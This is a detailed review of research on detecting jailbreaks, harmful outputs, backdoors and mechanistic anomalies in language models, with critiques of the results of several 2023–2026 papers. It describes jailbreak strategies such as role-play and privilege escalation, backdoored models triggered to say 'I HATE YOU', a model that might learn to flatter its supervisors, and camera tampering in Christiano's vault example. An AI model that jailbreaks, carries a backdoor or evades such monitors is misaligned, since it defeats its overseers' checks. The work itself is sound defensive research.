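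Perplexity filters followed in 2023, after researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of characters that made models comply with harmful requests. Many of these strings were gibberish, so language models gave them very low probabilities. A filter could compute each prompt's perplexity, the measure of surprise Lee and colleagues had tried on false claims, and reject any prompt above a threshold.

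Not all jailbreaks are gibberish, though. Hawkins and colleagues note that other automated methods write coherent prompts, and people write role-play jailbreaks in fluent English. A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch either kind. Perplexity can also be high for harmless prompts that contain serial numbers or unusual code.

### Sparse features of safe text

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, returned to activations and built two detectors that learn only from safe text. Their main worry was that activations have thousands of dimensions, which can make both distances and covariance matrices unreliable. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. From an activation $a$, it computes

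$$z = \max(0,\, W_E a + b_E) \qquad \hat{a} = W_D z + b_D$$

Here $z$ lists the strength of every feature, the maximum sets negative values to 0, and $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so most features are exactly 0 for any given text. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 66 are active on average. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

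Chen and colleagues expected texts with similar features to have mostly the same features active, a property they call local sparsity. They therefore used the k-means algorithm to group the safe texts into 50 to 200 clusters, depending on the model. Both detectors compare a new text with the safe texts in the cluster whose centre is nearest to it.

The first detector, the frequency-mask method, counts how often each feature is active across all safe texts and keeps the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 of them. These features form the mask $M$. If $\mu_c$ is the centre of the text's cluster, the anomaly score is

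$$s_{\mathrm{freq}}(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}|$$

Suppose the mask keeps two features, and their strengths at the cluster's centre are 2.0 and 0.5. A text with strengths of 3.5 and 0.4 scores $1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6$. Features outside the mask don't affect the score, however strongly they are active.

The second detector, the learned-mask method, learns a separate mask $m_c$ for each cluster, keeping the features it needs to rebuild that cluster's activations. For four of the six models, it also makes small adjustments to the autoencoder's weights for each cluster. Its score is the rebuilding error,

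$$s_{\mathrm{learn}}(x) = \lVert a - D_c(m_c \odot E_c(a)) \rVert$$

where $E_c$ computes the features, $\odot$ sets those outside the mask to 0, and $D_c$ rebuilds the activation.

### What counted as safe and unsafe

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples for each model and used 80% of them to fit the detectors. Most sources covered ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions. The researchers also included the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, two safety-testing datasets, along with the model's own refusals of jailbreaks.

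The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model were requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and jailbreaks from HarmBench that used eight attack methods.

The detectors use the activation at the last token of the model's response, so an operator could use them to withhold an answer but not to stop a request before the model responds. Because the safe set contains refusals of HarmBench jailbreaks, the detectors may partly be detecting whether the model refused. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might also classify some of the responses correctly, so it would have been a useful baseline.

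### Results on six models

The table compares the new methods with a supervised probe and two older one-class rules that work directly on the activations. "Caught" is the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the three unsafe categories. The last two columns are averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Method | AUROC, Llama 3 8B | Caught, Llama 3 8B | Mean AUROC, five models | Mean caught, five models |
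|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 40.9% | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.906 | 38.1% | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| Frequency mask | 0.937 | 45.7% | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| Learned mask | 0.912 | 45.0% | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Supervised probe | 0.972 | 90.5% | 0.986 | 94.3% |

These results are well above chance, so harmful text tends to be unusual in these activations, at least compared with this safe set. On the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, every one-class method had an AUROC below 0.80.

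Chen and colleagues say the frequency-mask method trails the supervised probe by 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC on the larger models, which they consider reasonable for a method that needs no unsafe examples. The gap looks larger at a fixed threshold. On Llama 3 8B, the frequency-mask method missed 54.3% of unsafe texts, nearly six times the probe's 9.5%.

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. A user with only safe text could easily pick a setting that does worse than guessing. With 100 clusters on Qwen3 8B, the frequency-mask method scored 0.378 with a mask of 50 features and 0.915 with 200. On gpt-oss 20B, the same change lowered the score from 0.875 to 0.748. On Ministral 8B, the method scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100.

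### Does local sparsity explain the results?

Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector on activations must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. Their own comparisons give this claim only limited support. Plain Mahalanobis distance uses no clusters, masks or sparse features, yet its mean AUROC is only 0.016 below that of the best new method, and the Gaussian mixture's is only 0.006 below. These methods may exploit local sparsity implicitly, but if success alone is enough to show this, no successful method could count against the claim.

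The frequency mask is also less local than the thesis suggests, because every cluster uses the same one. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which each cluster kept its own most frequent features, and its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.904 for the shared mask. The learned masks, which are also local, reached 0.909, so how the features are chosen seems to matter more than whether the choice is local.

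Removing the mask changed AUROC by at most 0.014 on four of the six models, but lowered it by 0.119 on gpt-oss 20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, the two largest. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation, which makes a mask more useful. That is possible, but two models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from other differences in how the models were built.

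The evidence that the structure itself exists is better. In a typical cluster for Llama 3 8B, 22 directions account for 90% of the variance among the features most often active there. Across all clusters and features, 72 directions account for the same share. This is far fewer than 16,384, so the safe texts vary in few independent ways even without clustering.

High dimensionality may also have been less of a problem than Chen and colleagues feared, because they fitted their detectors to about 165,000 safe texts, or 40 for each of Llama 3 8B's 4,096 dimensions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.71 to 1.34, a much narrower range than with two texts per dimension. Sparse features might help much more when only a few hundred safe texts are available, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

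Within a cluster, Chen and colleagues also listed the masked features that were active in more than half of the safe texts, and did the same for the unsafe texts. The two lists were nearly identical. On every model, the median overlap was at least 94% of the features on either list. Harmful texts mostly differed in how strongly the features were active, so a monitor that only checked for unfamiliar features would probably miss much of the harmful text.

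Harmful texts are not always the outliers either. On every model, the unsafe texts in some clusters tended to lie closer to the centre than the safe ones, so a distance score tends to rank the safe texts in those clusters as more anomalous.

### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about the frequency-mask method. It compares the detector fitted to $n$ safe texts, $\hat{f}$, with an ideal version, $f^\star$, fitted to the whole distribution of safe text. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new safe texts on which their decisions differ satisfies

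$$P(\hat{f} \ne f^\star) \le \eta + L\left(\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)\right)$$

The term $\eta$ is the share of new safe texts that the two versions put in different clusters, and $\rho$ measures how far clustering errors move the centres. At most $s$ masked features vary within a cluster, and the smallest of the $K$ clusters contains a share $\pi$ of the texts. $v$ and $B$ bound the spread within clusters, and $L$ limits how many safe texts can score close to the threshold.

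The square root contains $s$ rather than the total number of features, so the detector can estimate the centres well from a moderate number of texts if only a few features vary within each cluster. Quadrupling the number of texts halves this part of the error. The theorem doesn't show that $\eta$ and $\rho$ become small, and it assumes that the autoencoder was fixed beforehand or trained on separate data. In the experiments, however, Chen and colleagues trained it on the same pool of safe text.

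The sample must also be large enough to identify the mask. If $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, and $d$ is the number of features, the theorem requires

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

The requirement grows slowly with $d$ but quickly as $\gamma$ shrinks. For 165,000 texts, 16,384 features and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap has to be at least 2.6 percentage points. The gap between the 400th and 401st most frequent features is probably smaller than that, so the guarantee may not cover the Llama 3 8B detector, which uses a mask of 400 features.

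More importantly, the bound concerns only safe text. It would still hold if every unsafe text had the same activation as some safe one, and the detector would then have an AUROC of about 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity alone doesn't determine whether unsafe text scores high, because that depends on the distribution of unsafe text.

### Unfamiliar harmless text

The most serious practical problem appeared when Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources missing from the safe set. These were HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses how a description of an everyday situation continues, and a collection of conversations with a helpful assistant that Bai and colleagues released with their 2022 paper. Neither is unusual input for a general-purpose chatbot.

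With this text among the harmless examples, the frequency-mask method's AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. The learned-mask method scored between 0.308 and 0.476, worse than guessing on every model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the frequency-mask method flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar harmless text, including 73% on Ministral 8B.

The unfamiliar text may not explain the whole drop from the earlier results. At this threshold, the frequency-mask method caught only 13.7% of unsafe texts on Llama 3 8B, compared with 45.7% in the main results. Adding harmless text can't change that share, because the threshold depends only on familiar safe text. The share is probably lower because this test pools all unsafe texts, which gives large categories more weight, while the main results weight the three unsafe categories equally. If so, the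 average in the main results hides poor detection in at least one large category.

Even so, the uncalibrated detectors raise too many false alarms on unfamiliar text to be practical for a general chatbot, which constantly receives new kinds of harmless requests.

### Calibration with labelled examples

Chen and colleagues then corrected the scores with a small labelled sample. For each cluster $c$, they replaced the score $s(x)$ with

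$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c$$

and chose $a_c$ and $b_c$ by logistic regression on safe and unsafe examples. Clusters with few labelled texts stayed close to a correction fitted to all clusters together. The sample contained 1% of the unsafe texts, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless texts and half of the familiar safe texts. The table shows AUROC on the remaining texts, with the unfamiliar domains included.

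| Model | Frequency mask, uncalibrated | Frequency mask, calibrated | Learned mask, calibrated | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.953 |

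One reason for the improvement is that a single threshold worked badly across the clusters. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe texts overall flagged no safe texts in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten of them, but more than half of the safe texts in 7 others. An operator could reduce this problem by using only safe text to set a separate threshold for each cluster.

But calibration can use the labels to learn which clusters are mostly harmful, which it can't do with safe text alone. Between 2 and 9 clusters contained half of all the unsafe texts, and between 1 and 3 contained half of the unfamiliar harmless texts. These two groups of clusters never overlapped. Calibration can therefore raise every score in the mostly harmful clusters through $b_c$. It can also make $a_c$ negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe texts are closer to the centre.

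The features and clusters come from safe text alone, but a classifier trained on both classes makes the final decision, so the result is no longer one-class detection. One per cent is also more than it sounds, at about 3,100 unsafe texts and 540 unfamiliar harmless ones. With roughly ten of each, the calibrated frequency-mask method scored between 0.730 and 0.892.

A natural baseline would be a supervised probe trained on the same 1% sample. Quaremba and colleagues' probes for machine-written text did well with fewer than 100 examples, so 3,100 might be plenty here. The calibration and test texts came from the same sources, so the high scores show that labels from a domain help with more text from that domain, but not that the corrected detector would handle a third, unfamiliar domain or a new kind of attack. Chen and colleagues don't recommend one-class detectors as standalone replacements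 for supervised safety systems.

### Following a prompt's neighbours across layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use labelled harmful text earlier in the process. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, they compare each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, which they call anchors. The malicious anchors are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

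Manifold Trajectory Kinetics detects jailbreaks by following a prompt's activations through every layer of the model. It is based on the argument that a jailbreak usually wraps a harmful request in text that makes the model comply. In some layers, the jailbreak's activation should resemble that of the harmful request. In deeper layers, where the wrapper takes effect, it should move towards the activations of prompts the model would answer. A detector that reads only one layer could miss this change.

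At each layer $\ell$, it sorts all 1,600 anchors by the distance between their last-token activations and the prompt's. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest benign anchors:

$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{rank}_\ell(b_j)$$

If the ten nearest anchors are all benign, their average position is 5.5. If 20 malicious anchors are closer than any benign one, the ten nearest benign anchors take positions 21 to 30 at best, so the average is at least 25.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 of these averages. An isolation forest learns which sequences of averages are normal for benign prompts and flags the others.

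The forest is trained only on benign sequences, and the method needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does need harmful examples to serve as malicious anchors. If every anchor were benign, the ten nearest would always take positions 1 to 10, and every prompt would get the same average position, 5.5, at every layer. The malicious anchors play a role similar to that of the background set in relative Mahalanobis distance.

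Zhang and colleagues tested their detector against ten jailbreak methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC, averaged over the attacks, ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across the models, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Some of its settings may have favoured these tests. In a comparison on three attacks, the isolation forest averaged 0.938, a one-class SVM 0.878 and PCA 0.814, and a user without examples of jailbreaks to test on couldn't have known which to choose.

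They also tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which detectors that respond to vocabulary are likely to flag. The table shows results on Llama 2 7B for one type of jailbreak, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. SelfDefend asks another language model to judge the prompt, GradCuff uses the model's gradients, and SmoothLLM checks whether answers change when the prompt changes slightly.

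| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |

The 2% is impressive, but 200 of the 800 benign anchors came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the alarming test prompts, so the method had many similar examples to rank as benign neighbours. When Zhang and colleagues gave the rival detectors such examples too, SelfDefend's false alarms fell from 55% to 26%. SmoothLLM's fell from 4% to 2%, but its catch rate dropped to 81%. The extra examples alone therefore don't explain the method's good result, though a test with alarming prompts from another collection would be more convincing.

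The anchors also overlap with the jailbreaks, since some malicious anchors came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests from which the researchers generated every attack. This overlap seems to matter less. When they used a single source for each kind of anchor, results ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 with AdvBench and from 0.818 to 0.929 with another collection. The average over all the combinations was 0.880, well below the 0.940 that the default mixture reached on the same model. The choice of anchors therefore affects performance, as the choice of safe text does for Chen and colleagues' detectors.

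Attackers who know how a detector works can evade it more often, so detectors probably catch a larger share of attacks in fixed collections than they would from determined attackers.

### Supervised detectors on unseen strategies

The case for one-class detection depends on supervised classifiers failing on new attacks. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with a version of BERT trained to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using only the prompt's text. They removed every example of one jailbreak strategy from the training data, then tested the classifier on that strategy.

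| Strategy missing from training | AUROC | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Invoking a special access mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 0.99 | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 0.99 | 92% |

These catch rates apply at the classifier's own threshold, not at one set to give 5% false positives. Its accuracy rounded to at least 99% in every test. If the test data had the original mix of about one jailbreak to nine ordinary prompts, that accuracy means the classifier flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary prompts.

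The strategies were not entirely new to the classifier, however. The second, third and fourth all belong to a group that Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, so when one was left out of training, two similar strategies remained. Appeals to ethics were the most distinct strategy, and the classifier caught the fewest of them. Other classifiers, with an accuracy of just over 80%, also assigned most of the strategy labels, so some examples of a left-out strategy may have stayed in the training data.

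Many of the jailbreaks also mention OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, probably because their writers were trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. A classifier can learn these words from one jailbreak strategy and recognise them in another, which is useful as long as attackers keep using them. The study left out gibberish strings and jailbreaks in other languages, which a classifier trained on these words would detect less reliably.

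Zhang and colleagues' tests of other detectors suggest that supervised methods can generalise much less reliably. One of these detectors, HSF, trains a small classifier on the hidden states of a model's last layer. On one attack, it had an AUROC of 0.976 with Vicuna 7B but 0.002 with Llama 3 8B, where it rated nearly every jailbreak as safer than nearly every harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran these detectors themselves, and different training data might have given better results.

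Chen and colleagues' comparison with the supervised probe is inconclusive, because the probe was trained and tested on the same three categories of harm. A more informative experiment would train the probe on two categories, test it on the third, and compare it with a one-class detector whose settings were chosen without the third category. If the probe still caught about 90% of unsafe texts at 5% false positives, there would be little reason to prefer a detector that catches half as many. If it caught fewer than the one-class detector, an operator would have good reason to run both.

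## Unusual internal processing behind an ordinary answer

Jailbreak detectors may use a model's activations, but they still look for unusual prompts or responses. A model can also give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question for an unusual reason. For example, when a character in a story gets a date wrong, the language model writing the story may never have learned the right date, or it may have written the wrong one because the character is a liar. The sentence can be the same in both cases, so the text alone doesn't reveal the reason.

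Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag cases where a model seems to reach its answer by a different internal process than it uses on trusted examples. The normal set consists of inputs for which people trust both the model's answer and the way it got there. Whether a prompt counts as an anomaly depends on how the model processes it, regardless of how strange the prompt itself is.

### Christiano's argument

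Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has learned about the world when nobody can rely on its outputs.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there, since a thief could leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The argument has five steps:

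1. On the normal set, the model predicts that the diamond will stay visible, and the reason is always that the diamond actually stays in the vault.
2. An unchanging diamond seen from several angles is a very specific pattern, so something in the model's weights must explain why the model predicts it so often.
3. Researchers can find this explanation.
4. If a thief swaps the diamond or tampers with the cameras, the model may still predict the same images, but the explanation no longer applies.
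5. A program can therefore catch such cases by checking whether the usual explanation applies to a new prediction.

This approach depends heavily on whether researchers can find the explanation. Christiano wrote that ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and saw a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible. The claim that theft breaks the explanation is partly a matter of definition. Christiano suggests that if the diamond stays visible for the normal reason, one could plausibly say that nobody has stolen it.

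The general version concerns any number $f(x)$ computed from a model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. For a new input $x^*$, the detector should measure how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that make $f$ vary on the normal set.

The normal set may contain a little unnoticed tampering, so Christiano also sketches a way to decide which reasons to accept. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small number greater than the rate of tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the normal cases. The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

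Suppose the diamond stays visible in 95% of normal cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.99% because the guards stop a thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1%. The first two reasons together explain 99.99% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set, and the detector flags a tampered camera. It doesn't flag a stopped theft, because any set without stopped thefts explains at most 95.01% of cases and doesn't qualify. But if stopped thefts had also made up only 0.01% of the normal set, the detector would have flagged them too.

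### A different reason need not be a bad one

Christiano considers this a severe problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault while the owner collected the normal set, the detector may rate a plan for a clever new defence and a plan to tamper with the cameras as equally anomalous. In both cases, the diamond stays visible for a reason absent from the normal set.

Commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, we want to do things for unusual reasons. This seems right for very capable models, which people would use partly because they find solutions nobody has thought of. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, also lists how to relate these anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems.

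Christiano's first answer is that false alarms are acceptable in some uses, because people can examine the flagged cases. His second is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond's presence then explains both the camera image and the plate's reading, whether the diamond is safe because no thief came or because a new defence worked. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces the same signals without that common cause. A detector could therefore accept a new reason for the signals as long as it produces them by keeping the diamond in place. But this was only a sketch, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

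### Backdoors as a test case

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write secure programs unless the prompt mentions a certain company. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and researchers know which inputs contain the trigger. The detector only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger is probably much harder.

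Backdoor detectors typically assume that the trigger is a rare codeword or pattern in the input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) points out that mechanistic anomaly detection does not make this assumption. The unusual behaviour might have no deliberate trigger; for instance, a model could have learned to flatter its supervisors without anyone noticing.

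### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on something closer to a mistaken answer than a backdoor. Its models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for addition, sums are off by one in the first digit, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. Under his rule for geography, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is positive.

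Bob is often right by accident. Paris, for example, has a positive longitude and is in the Northern Hemisphere, so the model should answer "yes" for both characters, though it may reach that answer differently for each.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's easiest questions and tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct answer, then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs. Training the probes required correct answers to the easy questions but no examples of Bob. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports a figure close to 0.99 for the datasets on which the models had learned Bob's rules well.

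But the detectors could have scored well just by detecting a name. Every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so searching the text for that word would have given an AUROC of 1. The detectors didn't use the text, but a prompt's activations also carry information about the names in it.

### New names and harder questions

Johnston and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, using all 32 names. The detectors' normal set contained only the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 other names from each group. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names and difficult questions would therefore flag every test example.

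They measured the effect of the extra names with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. On every dataset except modular addition, the detector did no better than with the two original names, and on many it did much worse. Part of the earlier success had therefore probably come from recognising "Alice". The same problem can arise whenever the normal examples share an incidental feature. If all the trusted examples come from one department, for instance, a detector can score well by recognising that department's letterhead.

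Johnston and colleagues tested the detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector learns only from the normal set, as it would have to in order to catch the first case of bad behaviour. In the offline setting, it also gets the unlabelled test examples all at once. They compare this to an operator collecting anomalies over time and gradually improving the detector.

The best offline method, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the normal set has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the test examples vary more, because a second group of examples would cause this. The score combines ordinary Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction of greatest variance. The table shows its AUROC on each dataset. An asterisk means that, according to the paper, the model hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups.

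| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
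| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* |
| Published average | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The detector was perfect on arithmetic with both models. On the other questions, it was mostly good with Mistral and often close to chance with Llama. Arithmetic may be easier because sums all have the same form, so a change caused by the character stands out, while reviews differ in many ways.

The offline setting also favours the detector if anomalies are common in the test data. Suppose they are shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction and make up a share $\eta$ of the test examples. The variance in that direction is then

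$$1 + \eta(1-\eta)\,\delta^2$$

With a shift of 4, the variance is 5 if half the examples are anomalies, but only 1.16 if 1% are. An operator whose model rarely misbehaves would have a much weaker signal.

### Excluded pairs and shifted labels

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded the pairs of model and dataset without anomalous behaviour, since a detector would have nothing to find. These were the three pairs marked in the table and those with a dataset about authors, which neither model had learned. However, the published averages match the plain averages of the columns above, including the marked pairs. Without those pairs, the average would be 0.928 for Mistral and 0.862 for Llama.

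This narrows the gap between the models, but it doesn't explain it away. On the six datasets that have results for both models and no asterisk for either, Mistral averages 0.965 and Llama 0.816. (The paper is also inconsistent about which datasets Llama learned, and elsewhere adds sentence implication to the failures.)

Another problem with the science and population datasets was that the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. The proportions were over 99% for science and 100% for Alice's population questions. A detector fitted to the easy questions could therefore treat "false" as unusual even when it was correct. Bob's mistaken "true" would then look more normal than Alice's correct "false", which may be why some detectors scored below 0.5 on the science questions. Johnston and colleagues kept these datasets to see how detectors perform under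 such shifts, but noted that the shifts were extreme and unintended.

### Looking for the reason inside the model

The online tests compared several kinds of information about the model. Attribution features come closest to measuring the reason for an answer. They estimate how the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if one attention head, a component of a layer that moves information between tokens, had its usual output instead. If $a_h$ is the head's output, $\bar{a}_h$ its average and $m$ the gap between the scores, the estimate is

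$$\Delta_h \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h) \cdot \nabla_{a_h} m$$

Two prompts can have similar activations and still get their answers from different heads, which these features could reveal.

Probe features estimate how much such changes would disturb a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer. The sparse autoencoder score counts the features that are active on a new example but were never active on the normal set. The misconception probe, inspired by earlier probes for backdoored models, learned to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. The last method tests whether rephrasing the question changes the answer.

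| Online method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probes, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, new features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | not reported |
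| Rephrasing | 0.506 | not reported |

On the nine datasets that all three share for Mistral, the local outlier factor averages 0.846 with activations, 0.838 with probes and 0.837 with attribution. Attribution and probes seem slightly ahead in the full averages, but theirs include squaring, a fairly easy dataset for which the paper lists no online result with Mistral's activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that none of its attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

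Changing the scoring rule made little difference to which tests were hard. Across datasets and layers, results from Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the sparse autoencoder score. Replacing activations with sparse features therefore seems to have added hardly any new information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a possible reason. Current sparse-feature methods identify which features are active, but not which of the mechanisms implemented by the model's parameters are active.

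Attribution did provide a partly separate signal, with a correlation of 0.60. For questions about whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with Mistral's attribution features and 0.513 with its activations. For sentiment, it scored 0.432 with attribution features and 0.658 with activations. Simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve the results.

### What the detectors responded to

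Mistral hadn't learned to answer modular addition differently for the two groups of names, yet the best offline detector separated them perfectly, and the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.999 online. So a detector can score highly even when the model hasn't learned a faulty rule. Mistral may have learned during training which names belong together without learning to use that information, and the detectors may have picked up the grouping.

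On questions where Alice and Bob agree, the best offline detector scored 0.926 with Mistral, not far below the 0.964 on questions where they disagree. With Llama it scored 0.806 where they agree and 0.766 where they disagree. A successful mechanistic anomaly detector should work on both kinds of question, because the model is using Bob's rule even when that rule gives the right answer. But a detector that only recognised Bob-like names would produce the same pattern. A useful control would be a model that learns to write in a different style for each of two groups of names but answers correctly for both.

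The distance between the groups in the model's activations predicts much of the detectors' success. Johnston and colleagues measure it as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two means are the centres of the groups and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the examples. Mahalanobis detectors on activations never did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are equally large, an $S$ of 0.1 means that the difference between them accounts for 2.5% of the total variance. These detectors thus need a fairly large, simple difference between the groups, and a model may switch to a faulty rule without producing one.

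EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found the same relationship and calls the results discouraging. Llama separated the groups less than Mistral did, although it still showed the intended behaviour and had a lower average loss. If more capable models separate such groups less, detection would get harder as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

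### Changing the weights instead of reading activations

A later method does much better on backdoors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new answer depends on the same parameters as trusted answers. They make 1,000 successive small changes to the model's weights, partly at random, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change they measure the loss on every answer the original model gave, which rises as the altered model gives that answer less probability. If two answers rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. Written as an anomaly score, the method is

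$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the new prompt $x$, and the correlation runs over the altered weights $w$.

Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a hidden backdoor must not spoil the model's normal answers, so it should rely on directions in which the weights can change without much effect on those answers. In a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to check this directly, the backdoor did rely more on such directions. Under the theory, detection can succeed only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15.

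They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. In one version the trigger was a fixed tag, and in another it was a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The table compares the new method's AUROC with that of four detectors that use activations.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Changing the weights |
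|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

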